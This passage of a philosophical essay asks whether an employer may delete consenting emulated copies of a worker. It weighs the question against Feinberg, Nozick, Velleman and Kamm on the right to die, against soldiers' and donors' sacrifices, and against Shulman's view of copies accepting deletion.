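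Ines's original agreement resembles both. It commits each copy for an hour and doesn't let it withdraw, and if the copies are new people, the money goes to someone other than those who die. Asking each copy at the end makes the arrangement an ordinary, revocable waiver. Feinberg's account would then seem to permit the deletion, because he described a right to live or die as one chooses and did not limit it to deaths that benefit the person who chooses.

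However, Feinberg thought that a state could ban the spring rite without denying anyone's right to life. The rite would leave widows and orphans and deprive the community of many of its young men. Public opinion might push men into taking part, so nobody could be sure that they had really volunteered. Ines's copies leave no orphans, since she is still there to look after anyone who depends on her. But the doubt about whether people really volunteered applies fully to workers whom a firm has picked for their willingness. A lawmaker could accept everything Feinberg wrote about the right to die and still forbid employers to delete copies.

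### Selling one's own life

Feinberg described a more extreme position, close to a libertarian one, on which a free adult may permanently give up any right, including the right to life, as long as the choice is informed, well considered and uncoerced. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Such views build on an idea that Feinberg shared. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes him as writing that the life a reckless person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else".

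This is the most useful theory for the firm, but it does not support the deal the firm made. If the fourth copy is a new person, its life belongs to the copy, so Ines could not sell it. The firm would have to buy the right from the copy after the split. It might offer to pay a friend of the copy's choice in return for an irrevocable right to delete the copy at the end of the hour. If the copy then begged to live in its last minute, a strict libertarian would have to let the firm go ahead. Feinberg would not let it, because on his view the copy can waive its right to life but cannot permanently give it up.

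Feinberg also had a practical objection. He doubted that anyone could gather enough evidence of a free choice to overcome the presumption that nobody in their right mind would sell their right to life. A state could therefore refuse to enforce any such sale, even if these sales were valid in principle. Emulation might provide better evidence, because an assessor could restart the copy from one saved state and ask it in a hundred different ways whether it agrees to be deleted. But this would create a hundred more copies, each of which could bargain over its own life.

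### Lives that people trade for benefits

In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), David Velleman denies that people may end their lives just because they would gain by it. He accepts that we should usually defer to people about what is good for them, including whether their life is worth living to them. He was trying to work out why he had felt insulted when, during his chemotherapy, another philosopher defended his own right to live and die smoking.

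Velleman argues that what is good for you is worth caring about only because you matter, much as a means is worth having only because of its end. He concludes that nobody can weigh benefits against the value of the person who receives them. Someone who trades their life for benefits treats themselves as one more thing to be exchanged. He thinks this is also why people may not sell themselves into slavery, even on excellent terms.

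Velleman does make an exception for patients in such pain that they can no longer pursue any aim except relief. He thinks death may then be a way of respecting the person whom the pain is destroying. This exception doesn't cover the fourth copy, which can reason and plan as well as it could at nine o'clock. The smoker at least enjoys his cigarettes, whereas the copy gives up its life to save its employer money. Velleman also thinks it is wrong to help people do what they may not do, so he would blame the firm even if the copy had suggested its own deletion.

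Velleman objects to trading a person for things that are merely good for someone, so his argument is weaker against people who die for others. A woman who drowns while saving a child has acted out of concern for another person, and she need not have treated her own life as something to trade. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to a copy that dies to protect profits than to one that dies to protect people.

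He also worries, independently of this theory of value, that legalising assisted dying may remove some of the conditions that make people's lives worth living, simply by giving them the option of death. An emulation whose colleagues all accept deletion might have to explain every day why it is worth the cost of running.

Frances Kamm (1997), in *A Right to Choose Death?*, thinks Velleman's kind of argument proves too much. She argues that a person in unbearable pain can recognise the great value of being a person and still reasonably decline to go on living. She defends some assisted deaths in three steps. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine that relieves severe pain but also shortens the patient's life, because death is a lesser evil than the pain. Doctors may also cause other lesser evils on purpose for a patient's greater good, as when a surgeon amputates a healthy leg to reach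 a tumour. So when death is the lesser evil, a doctor may sometimes cause it on purpose to end the pain.

Consent is necessary at every step but never enough, because the death must also be better for the patient than the alternative. Kamm agrees that patients who ask to die waive their right not to be killed, but the doctor may still have a duty not to harm them, which their request does not remove.

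Kamm suggests a test for deaths that people seek for reasons other than pain. If we would not let a patient choose a drug that will soon kill them over a safer one to save money, then a doctor may not end a patient's life to save the family money. The copy's case fails this test more clearly, because the money belongs to the firm and archiving, the safer option, probably costs very little.

The firm's lawyer might get more help from Kamm's distinction between killing and letting die. She argues that if you are holding up a drowning swimmer and decide to stop, you let the swimmer die, even if you have to press a button to make yourself stop. The firm could say that it had been keeping the copy running at its own expense and merely stopped. But the firm also created the copy and made it dependent on that support. Stopping the program also leaves the copy's final state intact until the firm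 erases it or lets something overwrite it.

Kamm's distinction gives a copy that wants to stop one strong objection to being kept running. Competent patients may similarly refuse life-saving treatment, even for bad reasons, because the alternative is to force it on them. The firm could satisfy the copy's objection by archiving it, without deleting it.

### Soldiers, spies and organ donors

Officers sometimes order a few soldiers to hold a bridge while the rest of the army escapes, knowing that those soldiers will probably die. The soldiers may have little choice, since refusing a lawful order can lead to a court martial, although officers may ask for volunteers when the odds are very bad. Many people think such orders are acceptable, even though the soldiers consent less fully than the copies would if the firm asked each one, because other lives depend on the bridge and nobody has a safer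 way to hold it. The officer also doesn't intend the soldiers to die, and would be delighted if they all came back.

Suppose a charity offered to take Ines's copies and pay to run them. A firm that only wanted its computer back would agree, but a firm protecting its clients' secrets would refuse, because it needs the copies' memories to disappear. So the firm most clearly intends the copies to end when deletion protects a secret, which is also when deletion is hardest to replace.

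A spy who carries poison in case of capture is in a similar position to a worker that agrees in advance to be deleted. The American pilot Gary Powers had a poisoned needle with him when the Soviet Union shot down his plane in 1960. The CIA had left it to him whether to use it, and he didn't. If he had used it to protect colleagues, many people would have admired him. One of Shulman's treaty inspectors could reasonably think its own deletion worthwhile if it kept two countries from war and neither trusted anyone to guard an archived copy of it. An auditor would have a much weaker reason to accept deletion just to keep a client's accounts private.

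Living kidney donors accept a serious operation for someone else's benefit, but nobody intends to harm them beyond the loss of the kidney. They can back out beforehand, and the doctors can refuse. *Living kidney donation prior to euthanasia* (Massey, Bunnik and colleagues, 2026) describes three Dutch women who had severe psychiatric illness, wanted euthanasia, and offered a kidney first. The doctors judged the medical risks as if each woman would live a normal lifespan, and asked each to imagine living for years with one kidney. They turned one woman down because her kidney function was only moderate. She understood the risks and wanted to donate, but her consent was not enough even for the operation.

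The other two women donated. One of them later died by euthanasia. The second, in her sixties, had already received approval for euthanasia when she gave a kidney to a stranger. She called the donation a turning point, withdrew her request, and was in good physical condition ten years later. If the doctors had treated her as someone with no future, they might have taken risks whose consequences she would have had to live with. An employer could make the same mistake with a copy that has agreed to deletion, for example by giving it work that would traumatise anyone who had to remember it.

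Some patients also donate organs after an assisted death, and doctors in Australia increasingly arrange this. *Organ Donation After Oral Ingestion of a Voluntary Assisted Dying Substance* (Kantianis, Opdam and D'Costa, 2026) reports the first known donor who swallowed the lethal drug herself, a 55-year-old woman in Victoria. These patients first qualify for an assisted death on medical grounds, and the benefit to others is additional.

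Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012), in *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?*, want to go further for patients in intensive care whose doctors have decided, after talking to the family, to withdraw life support. Many of these patients die too slowly for surgeons to use their organs. With the patient's consent, surgeons could instead give an anaesthetic and remove the organs, including the heart, which would cause death. One donor could help up to nine people, and they estimate that Britain might gain up to 2,201 extra organs a year. They call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because the patient would have died anyway.

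Most transplant specialists follow the "dead donor rule", under which surgeons may not remove vital organs until the donor has died. Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries. The experts agreed that surgeons should never start removing organs before death, even if death is inevitable and the patient wants them to, but accepted donation after lawful euthanasia. Wilkinson and Savulescu's argument is still a serious challenge to the rule, because other patients die as a result of it and it may do little for a donor who has minutes left.

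But the argument does not extend to Ines's copies. It depends on carefully selecting only patients who would die anyway, whereas the copies would go on living if the firm did not end them. Even if the firm stopped running them, it could store them. The benefit is also much smaller, since an organ donor may save several lives and deleting a copy frees some disk space.

### Would you die a hundred million times?

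Shulman suggested that a copy could accept deletion even if it saw deletion as its own death. He wrote that a soldier who would die for her country might do so "a hundred million times", provided other copies carried on her life's projects and commitments.

This condition removes part of what makes a soldier's death so bad. An ordinary soldier may leave behind children without a mother, a half-built house and an unkept promise to a friend. If another copy of the soldier goes home, the children still have their mother, the house gets built and nobody grieves. The soldier who dies may find comfort in this, and so may Ines's fourth copy.

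A soldier who dies still doesn't go home, even if a copy of her does. Suppose she has no copies, but her sister promises to raise the children. The promise is very good for the children and makes it easier for her to go, but she loses the same 40 years of life. A copy would keep the promise better than a sister could, since it has the same memories and loves the children in the same way. Whether having a copy also makes the soldier's own loss smaller depends on what she wants. If she mainly wants her daughter to grow up with her mother, she loses little. If she wants to be there to see her daughter grow up, she loses nearly everything, and the copy only makes her more willing to accept the loss.

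The number of deaths matters too. A hundred million copies that each worked for an hour would do about 11,400 years of work. That might win a war, but each copy would die after only one hour of work. A soldier who would die to hold a bridge might not die to do an hour's guard duty, especially if her commander could store her afterwards instead of deleting her and use the same computer for the next guard. Even if she is willing to die for her country, her commander still needs a reason to end her life.

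Shulman also mentions consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and might replace one emulation with another that would do more good. Storing or deleting the first emulation would free the computer for its replacement, but only storage would leave a chance that the first could live again. A consequentialist would choose deletion only if storage did more harm than that chance was worth, as it might if the emulation knew how to build a weapon.

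Except on the libertarian view, then, the copy's consent does not seem to be enough. Consent matters because nobody may demand such a sacrifice of an auditor. But a death for others also requires that the cause be worth a life and that there be no reasonable way to serve it without the death. The inspectors might meet both conditions, but Ines's audits do not come close.

### If nobody dies

All of this changes if Ines loses only an hour of memory when a copy is ended. The firm has then killed no one, so the homicide laws do not apply. Velleman could not object that Ines had traded away a person, and she could sell that hour much as she sells any other hour of work, even though she won't remember it. Her agreement before nine would be an ordinary agreement to do a job, with no need for waiting periods or witnesses.

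The hour must still be decent. Doctors often give patients a sedative that leaves them awake during a procedure but unable to remember it. The doctor still has no right to be rough, because the patient feels the pain at the time. Similarly, an employer who frightened or humiliated a copy would wrong Ines, even though she would never know.

Pay and working hours would need new rules. Ines and her ten copies do eleven hours of work in 3.6 seconds, and she should presumably be paid for all of it. Limits on working hours exist partly to prevent exhaustion, which isn't a problem for copies that start fresh. But the limits also protect workers from rivals who will work longer for the same money, and an emulated worker who dislikes losing their memories may find that nobody will hire them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to protect that preference, as they have with workers who refuse to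 work on a holy day.

Enforcement would be harder than in an ordinary office, because no worker would remember a bad shift. Ines could read all ten audit reports without learning that her employer had screamed at the sixth copy for half an hour. A labour inspector could talk to a few randomly chosen copies each day before the firm deleted them, and tell Ines how they had been treated without revealing anything about the clients.
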